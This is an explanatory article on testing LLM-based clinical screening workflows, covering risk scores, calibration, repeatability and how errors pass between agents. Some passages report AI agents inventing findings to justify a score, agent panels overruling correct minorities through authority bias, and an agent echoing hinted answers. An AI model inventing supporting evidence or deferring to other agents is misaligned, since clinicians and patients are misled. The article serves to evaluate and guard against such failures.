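# Errors and hallucinations in clinical workflows where an AI agent's score informs a clinician's decision

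## The workflow and the kinds of error it can produce

Screening means looking for a condition in people not yet diagnosed with it. Clinics have long screened with questionnaires, blood tests and simple risk formulas. In a newer arrangement, software built on a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language) goes through each patient's record and gives a risk score. Other software of the same kind writes reasons for the score, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. The score and the reasons can each be wrong, and the clinician may act on either.

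### From record to decision

The workflow starts with the patient's record: clinicians' notes, laboratory results, prescriptions and scan reports. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health’s answer to EHR information overload*, Duke Health's chief digital officer spoke of records that run to thousands of pages, which few clinicians could read through before a routine appointment.

An agent is a software system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools or records. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if its intermediate results guide its later steps, if it calls on outside tools or databases, if it keeps a memory from step to step, or if several modules divide the work. They do not count a language model that answers a single medical question. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical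 AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, define a medical agent as a system with limited autonomy, in which a clinician must approve any high-impact decision.

The screening agent reads the patient's data and outputs a score, which may be a number or a category such as "high risk". A second agent reads the score and the record and writes a rationale, a short text that gives reasons for the score. The clinician reads both and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, order a test, or do nothing. A handoff is any point where an agent's output passes to another agent or to the clinician. The handoffs must preserve output integrity, which means that whatever reaches the clinician is accurate, traceable to the record, and unchanged in meaning since an agent produced it.

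*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that comes close to this plan. It screens patients for their risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. A language model adapted to the task estimates each patient's probability, and the system sorts patients into high, medium and low tiers. When a clinician picks a patient from the list, other components fetch the past year's notes and test results, identify warning signs using six fixed rules (such as a blood-sugar reading above a set limit), and look up passages in the American Diabetes Association's guidelines. A second language model turns all this into a five-part report. A checking component then compares the report with the data and marks discrepancies without changing the text. The clinician sees the report, the marks and the raw record on one page, and accepts or overrides the system's assessment.

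The risk factors in that report come from the six rules, but the probability comes from the language model, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the score. Such a report can therefore lack explanation faithfulness even when it has source support, meaning that the record backs every claim.

### An invented clinic

The worked examples from here on use an invented clinic, with made-up round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

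The workflow screens 1,000 patients a week for heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Of these patients, 50 (5%) have the condition and 950 do not. The screening agent scores every patient from 0 to 100 and flags those who score 60 or more. A second agent writes a rationale for each flagged patient. One clinician reads the score and the rationale and decides whether to refer the patient to a heart specialist.

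### Filtering use and advisory use

The protection a clinician provides depends on which patients the clinician sees. In filtering use, the score determines which patients a clinician reviews. In advisory use, the clinician reviews every patient, with the score as one input.

Suppose that in one week ten of the 50 patients with heart failure score below 60. In filtering use, nobody opens these patients' records, and no rationale exists for them. The clinic's managers can say that a human makes every referral decision, but this is true only for flagged patients, since the other ten were screened out by score alone. The managers are also unlikely to learn about missed patients from their own files. A false alarm comes to light when the clinician or the specialist finds nothing wrong, whereas a missed patient turns up months later, perhaps at another hospital.

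When the score is only advisory, the clinician may still catch the ten patients by noticing signs such as swollen ankles. But the clinician may also miss them, because people tend to follow automated recommendations and overlook what the software did not flag, a tendency called automation bias.

Which kind of use a clinic has depends on how its clinicians work as well as on the software. Clinicians using DIASENTINEL can open any patient's record in any tier. But Shueh and colleagues set the high-tier threshold at a point where it caught 72% of the patients in their validation data who went on to develop diabetes. A clinician who opened only that tier would be using the system as a filter and would not see the other 28% of future cases. Even in the low tier, 2.2% of patients in held-out data developed diabetes within the year, compared with 11.7% in the high tier.

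Lack of time pushes the clinic in the same direction. At three minutes a record, reviewing the invented clinic's 1,000 patients would take its one clinician 50 hours a week. So the clinic runs as a filter, and I expect a real clinic with the same staffing would gradually end up doing the same, regardless of its written policy.

### Six kinds of error

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*

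One paper sorts the errors it finds in clinical rationales into four types: factual contradiction, fabrication, contradiction of the source, and internal contradiction. All four are hallucinations, meaning generated claims that are false or that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports. A screening workflow needs two more categories, wrong scores and omissions. A search for false claims cannot find an omission because there is no claim to check.

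The examples in the table all use one invented patient, a 71-year-old woman with heart failure. Her record includes a heart attack in 2019, a nurse's note of swollen ankles, reduced kidney function, and a raised level of NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that increases when the heart is under strain.

| Error | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | A score that puts the patient on the wrong side of the flag | She scores 41, although she has heart failure |
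| Factual contradiction | A claim that medical knowledge refutes | "A raised NT-proBNP makes heart failure unlikely" |
| Fabrication | A claim that no reference supports or refutes | "17% of patients with this pattern enter hospital within a month" |
| Contradiction of the record | A claim that the patient's record refutes | "No ankle swelling" |
| Internal contradiction | Two claims in one rationale that cannot both be true | "Kidney function is normal" and, further down, "her impaired kidneys limit the choice of drugs" |
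| Omission | A clinically relevant fact that is in the record and missing from the output | The rationale leaves out the heart attack |

The errors differ in what it takes to catch them. An attentive clinician can spot an internal contradiction from the text alone and most factual contradictions from medical training. To catch "no ankle swelling", the clinician has to open the record. The missing heart attack is harder to catch because the clinician has to read the record without knowing what to look for, which is the work the agents were supposed to save.

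Some errors are hard to classify. For example, a rationale may mention a family history of heart disease when the record contains nothing about family history, so the record doesn't contradict the claim. Jang and colleagues define their source-related category broadly enough to include such claims, but their published rate for it covers only outright contradictions. In a clinic's own audit, the invented family history fits better under fabrication because nobody can trace it to any source.

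A wrong score is hard to identify from a single patient, because a score expresses a degree of risk and some low-risk patients do turn out to be ill. A sick woman with a score of 41 is a missed case, but proving that the screening agent is faulty requires a count over many patients.

### A right score with an invented reason

Suppose instead that the woman's score of 74 is correct, but the second agent writes that an ultrasound scan in May showed her heart pumping weakly. She never had a scan. She still gets her referral, and anyone who compared only scores with diagnoses would count the case as a success.

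The clinician, though, now believes that a scan exists, and so may not order one that they otherwise would have. The invented finding may also go into the referral letter, where the specialist will take it as fact, and the letter goes into the record that the screening agent reads next time. A clinician who doubts a score of 74 can most easily check it by reading the reasons given for it, but this does not help if the second agent can invent reasons for a wrong 74 that are as convincing as those for a correct one.

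Jang and colleagues hold that an unsupported claim in a rationale is itself the harm, because clinicians act on the reasoning as well as the conclusion. That is a little strong, since some unsupported claims don't change what anyone does. But their measurements show that a model can answer most questions correctly and still make many unsupported claims. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, working as a single agent, answered 87.5% of a set of exam-style medical questions correctly, yet on average the references refuted or could not confirm about 20% of the claims in a rationale. GPT-5.4-mini answered fewer questions correctly but had a lower share of such claims, about 15%. Across all four models in the study, better answers did go with fewer hallucinations, so accuracy is some guide. The percentages need careful interpretation because the questions came from exams rather than a clinic, and a claim that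 the references didn't address may still have been true.

### How far such workflows are in use

AI has become common in medicine. In *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, Vaidya (2026) reported a survey in which physicians' use of AI had risen sharply over the year, including for clinical decisions. AI agents are much rarer in clinical work. According to Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness*, 43% of the US health-system executives in a survey published in January 2026 were piloting or testing agents, and 3% had them in live workflows. Microsoft sells such technology, so it had little reason to understate the 3% figure.

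Most of the agents that hospitals run handle administration. Executives told Becker's Hospital Review about agents that sort IT requests, move appointments and help with billing codes. A vice president at Northwestern Medicine said of high-stakes clinical work that "we're still in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham's chief digital officer said her organisation had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* that technology leaders were still ruling out some uses of AI.

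Several systems in live use contain part of the workflow. Pennic (2026) reported in June, in *Houston Methodist Partners with HealthLeap to Launch AI-Driven Clinical Screening Platform*, that Houston Methodist has launched AI malnutrition screening for inpatients across its whole system. At Sentara Health, diagnostic algorithms assess patient data and a language model explains the findings in plain words to case managers, with links back to the chart, according to TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management*. Duke's Scout summarises the record with a link for every claim and leaves the decision to physicians. Since July, physicians across the organisation have been able to use it once they complete training. Shueh and colleagues state that DIASENTINEL runs on hospital premises.

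According to the law firm Steptoe, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app with a related division of labour, in which a fixed algorithm sets the insulin dose and a language model only conducts the conversation.

Testing has lagged behind adoption. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than two dozen health-system leaders, found significant gaps in validation and in the environments where hospitals could test AI before using it. Published research has a similar gap. Of the 223 studies of healthcare agents that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 103 relied mainly on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers) and 38 on simulations. Another 30 used past patient data without affecting anyone's care. Six were pilot deployments, and six were prospective studies, in which researchers follow a plan set in advance and the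 system's output may affect real patients.

*Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of an agent and included only 43 studies. Its results were much the same. Most studies took place in simulated or laboratory settings, and few measured safety outcomes. The searches for both reviews ended in late 2025, so they miss a year of rapid development. Ardic (2026), in a short review from November, still found little prospective evaluation in routine care. The tests of DIASENTINEL fit this pattern. Its developers tested its predictions on held-out patient records, its guideline search on 50 questions, and its checking component on clean reports and on reports in which they had planted errors.

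## Testing the screening agent's score

Developers' results come from their own patients, so a clinic that lets a score decide which records get opened needs to test the agent on its patients too. It needs to know how accurate the scores are, whether about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the predicted outcome, whether the same record gets the same score twice, and whether a small change in the instructions changes which patients the agent flags. It also needs to check results for separate groups of patients, because the agent can work badly for one group even when its average performance is good. The clinic chooses the threshold last because that choice depends on all these results.

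### Accuracy on local patients

The clinic starts with past patients whose diagnosis it knows. It runs the screening agent on their records as they stood before the diagnosis, since a later record may contain a specialist's letter that gives the answer away. The results fall into four groups. True positives (TP) have the condition and got a flag, and false negatives (FN) have it and got none. False positives (FP) got a flag without having the condition, and true negatives (TN) have neither. Four measures follow from the counts:

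- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of patients with the condition whom the agent flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged patients who have the condition.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = TN / (TN + FN), the share of unflagged patients who do not have it.

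Sensitivity concerns only patients with the condition and specificity only those without it. Predictive value mixes the two groups, so it depends on prevalence, the share of all screened patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In January 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, published a screening system in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. It searches clinical notes for signs of cognitive concerns, such as memory loss. One agent reads the notes and answers yes or no. Two others study its mistakes, one the missed cases and the other the false alarms, and two more use the findings to revise the first agent's instructions. According to Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, the study used more than 3,300 notes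 from 200 patients. Sensitivity was 91% on a balanced set, in which half the patients had cognitive concerns. On a validation set in which 33% had them, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 98%.

If the invented clinic's screening agent did as well as that on heart failure, a week's 1,000 patients would divide like this:

| | Heart failure | No heart failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 19 | 50 |
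| Not flagged | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In the invented clinic, 31 of the 50 flags are right (62%). This equals the sensitivity only because there happen to be 19 misses and 19 false flags. With the same sensitivity and specificity at 33% prevalence, about 94% of flags would be right. In CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), the group that built the Boston system takes its 98% specificity to mean that clinicians can trust a flag. That is fair at 33% prevalence, but more than a third of flags are wrong in the invented clinic, and about three-quarters would be wrong if only 1% of patients had heart failure.

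Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the agent classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The agent in the table gets 96.2% of patients right, but an agent that flagged nobody would get 95% right.

### Why sensitivity fell from 91% to 62%

CLAI attributes the fall to a "prevalence shift", because half the patients in the first set had cognitive concerns and only a third did in the second. A change in prevalence alone would not cause the fall. If a clinic removed some of the patients with concerns at random, the agent would still catch the same share of those who remained. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since a 29-point gap is large even for groups of a few dozen patients. Something else probably differed between the two sets or in how the researchers used them.

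*An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version with six agents, whose sensitivity fell similarly, from 84% to 61%. The paper's tables suggest several more likely causes.

One is tuning. The agents rewrote their instructions after studying the patients they had misclassified in the balanced set, and the researchers then measured sensitivity on those same patients, so the result may overstate how well the agents detect cases in new patients. With the original, untuned instruction, sensitivity fell only from 94% in the balanced set to 91% in the validation set. This is only limited evidence for the tuning explanation, because that instruction flagged most patients in the balanced set, including 36 of the 45 without concerns whom it classified, and a system that flags nearly everyone will miss few cases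 in either set. Tian and colleagues listed overfitting, which means fitting a system too closely to the examples used to build it, among the remaining problems.

The 100 patients in the balanced set also had more notes (2,228) than the 100 in the validation set (1,110). Prevalence cannot explain that difference either. Even if all the notes in the balanced set had belonged to the 50 patients with concerns, those patients would have averaged about 45 notes each. At that rate, the 33 patients with concerns in the validation set would have had about 1,470 notes, more than the whole set contained. The earlier version flagged a patient if any single note got a "yes", so patients with more notes had more chances of being flagged, whether or not they had the condition. Fewer notes per patient should therefore lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Both happened with the untuned instruction, whose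 specificity rose from 20% to 56%, and with two of the four instructions that a neurologist had helped write.

Part of the fall came from the researchers' decision to exclude patients for whom the model answered neither yes nor no. This removed 33 patients from the balanced set, six of whom had cognitive concerns, but only two from the validation set. In a working filter, a patient without a usable answer may get no review. If those patients count as unflagged, sensitivity falls from 74% in the balanced set to 58% in the validation set, a drop of 16 points instead of 23.

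These figures come from the earlier version, so they only suggest what went wrong in the published one. The researchers give another explanation in TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, saying they expected lower sensitivity from a conservative design. But the design was equally conservative on both sets. The cause matters because the remedies differ. CLAI proposes to adjust thresholds and recalibrate for prevalence, which would not fix instructions fitted too closely to 100 patients. Fixing those requires new patients whom neither the agents nor their developers have seen.

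Testing on new patients can also change which method scores higher. According to CLAI's summary, the agents outperformed human prompt engineering. They did so on the balanced set, with an F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV) of 0.93 against 0.87. On the validation set, however, the agents scored lower, at 0.74 against 0.81, according to HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026).

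### When experts re-read the misses

Clinicians had labeled the validation set by reviewing patients' charts, and they could be wrong too. Experts therefore re-read the cases in which the system and the chart review disagreed. Of 16 apparent false negatives, they judged the system's answer clinically appropriate in seven (44%). Since the system's sensitivity was 62%, 16 misses mean that about 42 patients were labeled as having concerns. If those seven were relabeled as having no concerns and nothing else changed, sensitivity would rise to about 74%.

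That is probably too generous. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that the experts re-read the records without knowing which classification had come from the AI, which is a real strength. But they re-read only the cases where the AI and the chart review disagreed. Re-reading those cases can turn an apparent error into a success, while cases that both got wrong are never checked again. A fair test would also have included a random sample of the cases where the two agreed.

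It is also unclear what "appropriate" means for a patient. The system had only the clinical notes, while the original reviewers had complete records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: AI can flag cognitive decline*. One of the researchers told Live Science that in many of these cases the system did not flag a patient because the notes did not describe a problem directly, even when a diagnosis appeared elsewhere in the record. That may be a reasonable reading of the notes, but a clinic that wants to find patients with the condition should still count it as a miss, though perhaps a less serious one because the patient has already been diagnosed. The clinic should also give its screening agent the list of diagnoses.

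### Whether 20% means 20%

A risk score is well calibrated if it matches how often the condition occurs, so about 20 in 100 patients scored at 20% should have the condition. To check this, the clinic groups patients into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of patients who turned out to have the condition. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of patients in each band.

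An agent can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the agent halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same even though every stated risk would change.

Recent studies mostly find that language models estimate risks poorly without adjustment to local data. *MedJev* (2026) tested a medical decision model that predicted an average 31.2% risk of death in hospital for patients of whom 2.6% died. Its expected calibration error was 0.286. Recalibrating the model, which means refitting its stated risks to observed outcomes, reduced the error to 0.007 without changing how it ranked patients. A general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a larger error of 0.426 before recalibration.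 The corrections did not always carry over between tasks, so a clinic's correction for heart failure may not work for kidney disease.

Correcting a score's calibration at one hospital may not correct it at another. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children that combines a language model with a conventional statistical one. Calibration can be measured by fitting a line between stated and observed risk on the log-odds scale, where a perfectly calibrated score has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In one group of patients, the intercept was −2.936 and the slope was 1.113. In a second group, from Düsseldorf, they were −0.060 and 0.513. If each pair describes a single fitted line, a stated risk of 90% corresponded to an observed risk of about 38% in the first group and 74% in the Düsseldorf group.

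Conventional models can also overstate risk. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, published in October 2026, compared GPT and Gemini models with two conventional models at predicting which students would screen positive for depression. All four ranked students about equally well. The language models overstated the risk, with calibration intercepts of −0.95 and −1.21, but logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did slightly worse at −1.39. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the best calibrated, at 0.25.

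Asking a model to explain itself before it gives a score can make the score less useful. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had two models predict deaths in hospital for 3,228 patients and read each risk from the probability the model assigned to its answer. When the models answered directly, these probabilities were well spread out. When they reasoned first, the probabilities moved towards 0 and 1, and for one model, gpt-oss-120b, the lowest confidence in any answer was 0.9998. In 71.7% of that model's rationales, a verdict appeared before the answer. A clinic could use scores like these for almost no ranking of patients, and moving the threshold from 60 to 40 would hardly change who is flagged. Jang, Chu and colleagues trained a model to set out the evidence for each outcome separately and give no verdict before the score. This reduced the average calibration error by 82.8% compared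 with the strongest earlier language-model method.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) also found that lightly retraining gpt-oss-120b on outcomes brought its stated risks closer to observed frequencies.

Older results were worse. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 heavily miscalibrated and a conventional model nearly perfectly calibrated. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the study still shows how a good Brier score can mislead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated risk and outcome, so lower is better. On a task where few patients had the outcome, GPT-3.5 scored 0.06, which looks far better than GPT-4's 0.219, but GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.517, barely better than guessing. When an outcome is rare, a model that gives nearly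 everyone a low risk gets a good Brier score without telling patients apart.

If a score has a validated formula, ordinary software should calculate it. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, published in July 2026, found that most language models working alone miscalculated EuroSCORE II, a formula for the risk of death after heart surgery, and most of them overestimated the risk.

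The invented clinic therefore can't treat a score of 74 as a 74% chance of heart failure until it has checked the scores against patients' outcomes. Clinicians act on the number they see, so the screen could instead show what the clinic has observed, for example that 60 of the last 100 patients with scores in the seventies had heart failure.

### The same record, scored again

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so identical input can produce different output. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering it makes the output more consistent, but *Same child, different risk*, a study of childhood obesity published in August 2026, notes that small rounding differences in the hardware can still switch a model between two closely matched answers. In that study, the models' decisions changed even though the clinical evidence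 stayed the same.

Researchers often measure repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the differences between patients with the differences between repeated runs on one patient. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) uses a common scale on which an ICC below 0.50 is poor and one above 0.90 is excellent. A high ICC can be misleading when the score is used as a filter, because even small changes in a score can move it across the cutoff. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (October 2026), models graded clinical summaries five times each. Every ICC was at least 0.88, but kappa, which measures agreement on categories beyond what chance would produce, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. In the invented clinic, a patient who scores 58, 61, 59 and 62 on four runs has a steady score but is flagged on only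 two of the runs.

The clinic should therefore count the flags that change between runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (July 2026) reran 234 cases after 30 days. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 97% of its answers, and ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each repeated 94%. These are good results, but if 6% of the invented clinic's flag decisions changed between runs, chance would determine whether 60 patients a week got a flag. Average performance would not reveal these changes. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (August 2026) found similar overall performance across three runs, although between 3.4% and 4.9% of individual classifications differed between runs.

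A clinic can test the score's consistency by scoring a few hundred records five times each, with extra records from patients close to the threshold, and repeating the test whenever the supplier updates the model. If too many flags change between runs, the clinic can average several runs, as the mental health study did with three. Averaging cannot correct a score that is consistently wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how language models put risk into words. The model with the highest consistency score for likelihood (0.96) had the lowest calibration score (0.18).

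### The same question in other words

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (November 2025) distinguishes repeatability (stability across runs with the same instructions) from reproducibility (stability across differently worded instructions). A clinic needs to test both, because someone will eventually edit the instructions.

Changing the instructions can greatly change a model's specificity. Tian and colleagues gave one model the same patients with different instructions. Specificity was 20% with the original question, 5% after the agents' first revision and 100% after their second. The second revision listed criteria, any one of which was supposed to mean "yes". They included "preserved independence in functional abilities" and the absence of delirium, and many healthy people meet both. The model raised no false alarms with these instructions, so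 it evidently did not follow them exactly. A clinician who read the instructions before use would have caught the mistake in the criteria. A later model that followed them more closely might flag nearly everyone.

Hints about the expected answer can also change an agent's verdicts. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (February 2026) describes a hospital test in which one agent judged whether doctors had been right to order blood cultures and a second agent checked its verdicts. When the first agent's instructions revealed that this was the question, it consistently agreed with the doctors. When the researchers told the second agent that the first might be prone to error, it overrode nearly all of the first agent's verdicts. After they rewrote both sets of instructions in neutral terms, sensitivity was 77.4% and specificity was 36.1%.

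The invented clinic could write five versions of its instructions to the agent, have a cardiologist confirm that they mean the same thing, run each on the same records, and count the patients whose flag depends on the version. The clinic then needs to protect the wording it chooses as it would any other part of the system, and test it again after every edit.

### Subgroups

An agent with an overall sensitivity of 62% could have a sensitivity of 70% for men and 50% for women. The clinic has to calculate sensitivity, specificity and calibration separately for groups that may differ, such as those defined by sex, age, ethnicity or first language. It should also check patients with short records separately, because an agent that reads notes has less information about patients who seldom see a doctor.

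Small numbers make it difficult to measure the score's sensitivity within a group of patients. In the data that Tian and colleagues used, more than 85% of patients in each set were white and fewer than ten were Black. At 33% prevalence, the validation set would include about three Black patients with cognitive concerns, too few to measure sensitivity. In the invented clinic, a group that makes up a tenth of patients would have about five cases of heart failure each week. Measuring a sensitivity of around 62% to within ten points either way takes about 90 cases, or 18 weeks.

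Similar error rates across groups don't show that an agent's score is accurate, because an agent that guessed at random would also treat every group alike. Brown and colleagues compared error rates by race, sex and age and found that GPT-4 was the fairest of their models, but it also predicted poorly.

A screening agent can also fail a population its developers did not have in mind. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (August 2026) tested whether AI tools could pick out messages that described a hazard among those from patients insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. No single tool reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity, nor did any of 217 combinations or any of 156 arrangements in which one tool screened for another.

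### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more patients who have the condition but also flags more who don't. Suppose that at a threshold of 40 the invented clinic's agent would catch 45 of the 50 patients with heart failure and wrongly flag 190 others. The clinician would then review 235 records a week instead of 50, which at three minutes each would take almost 12 hours instead of two and a half. The clinic would find 14 more patients in 185 extra reviews, or about one in every 13 reviews. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a missed case harms the patient and what else the clinician would do with the time. The second agent would also have to write 235 rationales, so the agents' owners should agree on any change to the threshold.

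In the Medicaid study, high sensitivity came with a large number of alerts. One arrangement caught 85.5% of hazards with 729 alerts per 1,000 messages, and another caught 93.9% with 878. Clinicians who read 729 of every 1,000 messages at random would have caught about 73% of the hazards, so most of the first arrangement's sensitivity came from the number of alerts. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* correctly concludes that such tools can work as a first screen with clinician review, but at 878 alerts per 1,000 messages, clinicians would still be reading almost all of them.

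A lower threshold can also make a model look better than it is. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (September 2026) compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The model less often gave a low risk to patients who later developed the complication. But it gave low risks less often to all patients, and the study found that this explained its advantage, not a better ability to tell patients apart. A fair comparison has the model and the specialists flag the same number of patients, then counts the cases each catches.

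The clinic should choose its threshold on one set of patients and measure the results on another. Otherwise it repeats the mistake of testing a system on the patients used to tune it.

### Finding the patients nobody reviewed

When a clinic uses the agent's score to filter records, nobody opens the unflagged ones. Tests on past patients do not show what the filter is missing now, so a clinician has to review a random sample of the unflagged records.

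In the table, 19 of the 950 unflagged patients (2%) have heart failure, so a sample of 150 would contain three of them on average. The chance that it contains none is about 0.98^150, or 4.8%. (The exact figure is 3.7%, because the clinic does not draw the same patient twice.) A sample of 50 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none, in which case the clinic might wrongly conclude that its filter was safe.

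When a random sample of *n* records contains no misses, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 150 records that is 2%, or 19 patients a week, the same number as in the table. A clinic that found no misses in its sample could therefore still have an agent with a sensitivity of 62%.

Reviewing 150 records takes seven and a half hours, three times as long as reviewing the week's flagged patients. The clinic could do this each week for four weeks after launch and then continue with a smaller sample. If the 600 records from those weeks contained 12 misses, the clinic could estimate that it was missing between about 10 and 33 patients a week. With 31 caught each week, sensitivity would be between about 48% and 76%, which is a wide range but enough to rule out 91%.

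The clinic can learn more from the same hours of review by reading more records from just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, provided it weights the results. In the threshold example, 185 of the 950 unflagged patients score between 40 and 59, and the other 765 score lower. If the clinician reads 100 records from the first group and 50 from the second, each miss found in the first group counts as 1.85 misses and each miss found in the second counts as 15.3. The clinician still needs to sample the low scorers, because a patient whose heart failure the agent has missed completely may score 5.

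The reviewer should not see the scores, and the sample should include a few flagged records so that the reviewer does not assume every patient is well. Some misses will not be visible in the record, because a patient whose breathlessness nobody wrote down looks healthy in it. To look for these misses, the clinic can offer part of the sample an NT-proBNP blood test, which does not depend on the notes.

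## How errors pass from one agent to the next, and what stops them

The tests so far cover only the screening agent. In the workflow, a second agent builds on its output, so a small misreading can reach the clinician as a firm statement.

### One misread line

Suppose the invented clinic screens a 66-year-old man with long-standing lung disease. His family doctor has written, "Breathless on stairs. ?HF, echo requested." HF means heart failure, the question mark means that the doctor only suspects it, and an echo is an ultrasound scan of the heart. The man does not in fact have heart failure. The line passes through the workflow like this:

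1. The screening agent reads the suspicion as a diagnosis. It lists "history of heart failure" among its findings and gives the man a score of 82.
2. At the handoff, the second agent receives the score, the list of findings and the record. The question mark survives only in the record.
3. The second agent has to give reasons for an 82, and the list already contains a good one. It writes that the man has "known heart failure with worsening breathlessness". Nobody had recorded that his breathlessness was getting worse.
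4. The clinician refers him and copies "known heart failure" into the letter. From there the diagnosis enters the record, apparently confirmed by a clinician.

The second agent could have caught the mistake by going back to the note, but its instructions were to explain the score, not to check it. The harm can go beyond a wasted appointment, because a doctor who thinks the diagnosis is settled has less reason to look again at the man's lungs.

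A misreading can also lower a score. If the screening agent reads "?swelling from tablets" as an established side effect, a woman with heart failure might score 52 instead of 74. She then gets no rationale because her score is below the clinic's threshold, so any check meant to protect such patients has to run before the clinic applies that threshold.

### What a bare score discards

If the screening agent hands over only a number, nobody downstream can tell an 82 that rests on a specialist's diagnosis from an 82 that rests on a misread question mark. For the man with lung disease, the two kinds of handoff would look like this:

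| | Bare score | Score with its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 82 | 82 (79 to 84 in five runs) |
| Main evidence for | Not passed on | "?HF, echo requested", family doctor, 3 March |
| Main evidence against | Not passed on | Lung disease, which also causes breathlessness |
| Missing information | Not passed on | No echo result and no NT-proBNP test |

The quoted line gives the second agent and the clinician a chance to notice the question mark. The narrow range of scores does not help them catch the error, because an agent that misreads the line the same way each time will give similar scores. The clinic therefore needs to pass on the evidence as well as a measure of uncertainty.

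### Panels that agree too easily

Much of the research on how medical agents influence each other concerns panels, in which several agents discuss a case and settle on one answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six such systems on 14,400 cases from three sets of written medical questions and three sets of questions about medical images. Their method, MedAgentAudit, used an auditing agent, which they had compared with medical experts, to check for ten kinds of failure at fixed points without taking part in the discussion.

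In 16.63% of cases, an agent stated a fact or described an image feature that the source did not support. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but described the specimen label as a surgical clamp and the picture as a scene from an operation. Later agents built on this description, and the panel unanimously chose a wrong answer.

Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence at least once in 98.42% of cases. The rate at individual points in the discussion was 86.89%. Repeating a correct view does no harm, so these figures are not error rates, but a clinician may mistake agreement among several agents for several separate opinions. A review step can help, as in one case where the discussion changed course after the review raised the possibility that a study of 30 attempts might be too small to dismiss two misplaced breathing tubes.

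Authority bias, which is accepting a view because of the role of the agent that gave it, affected 28.76% of cases. In a case about a pelvic scan, two specialist agents kept to answer A, but the agent combining the views followed the one labeled "Radiology" and chose B. Such a label is only an instruction to a language model and gives the model no extra training in reading scans. The invented clinic's second agent could defer to the screening agent's score in the same way, especially if the second agent's instructions call the score "validated".

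Authority bias became more common as the discussions went on. It occurred in 35.30% of first attempts to combine the agents' views, 63.23% of second attempts and 68.75% of third attempts. Some of the rise may come from the cases themselves, because panels that agree early do not need a third round, so later rounds contain harder cases. The mix of systems also changes between rounds, but that cannot fully explain the rise, since the rate rose from 42.4% to 72.1% within one system, MedAgents.

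In 5.11% of all audited cases, a minority of agents had the right answer but the panel kept the majority's wrong one. Correct minorities must have been overruled at a higher rate than that, because the total includes cases with no correct minority. In one case, an agent detected that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two others outvoted it. In another, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the agent that combined their answers attributed the conflict to terminology.

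Zhu and colleagues conclude that many consequential errors arise at handoffs, where a claim can lose the link to its source and seem more plausible each time an agent reuses it. Their percentages may not apply to the invented clinic, whose two agents work in sequence and read full patient records, but the man's question mark disappears in much the same way as the pathology label did.

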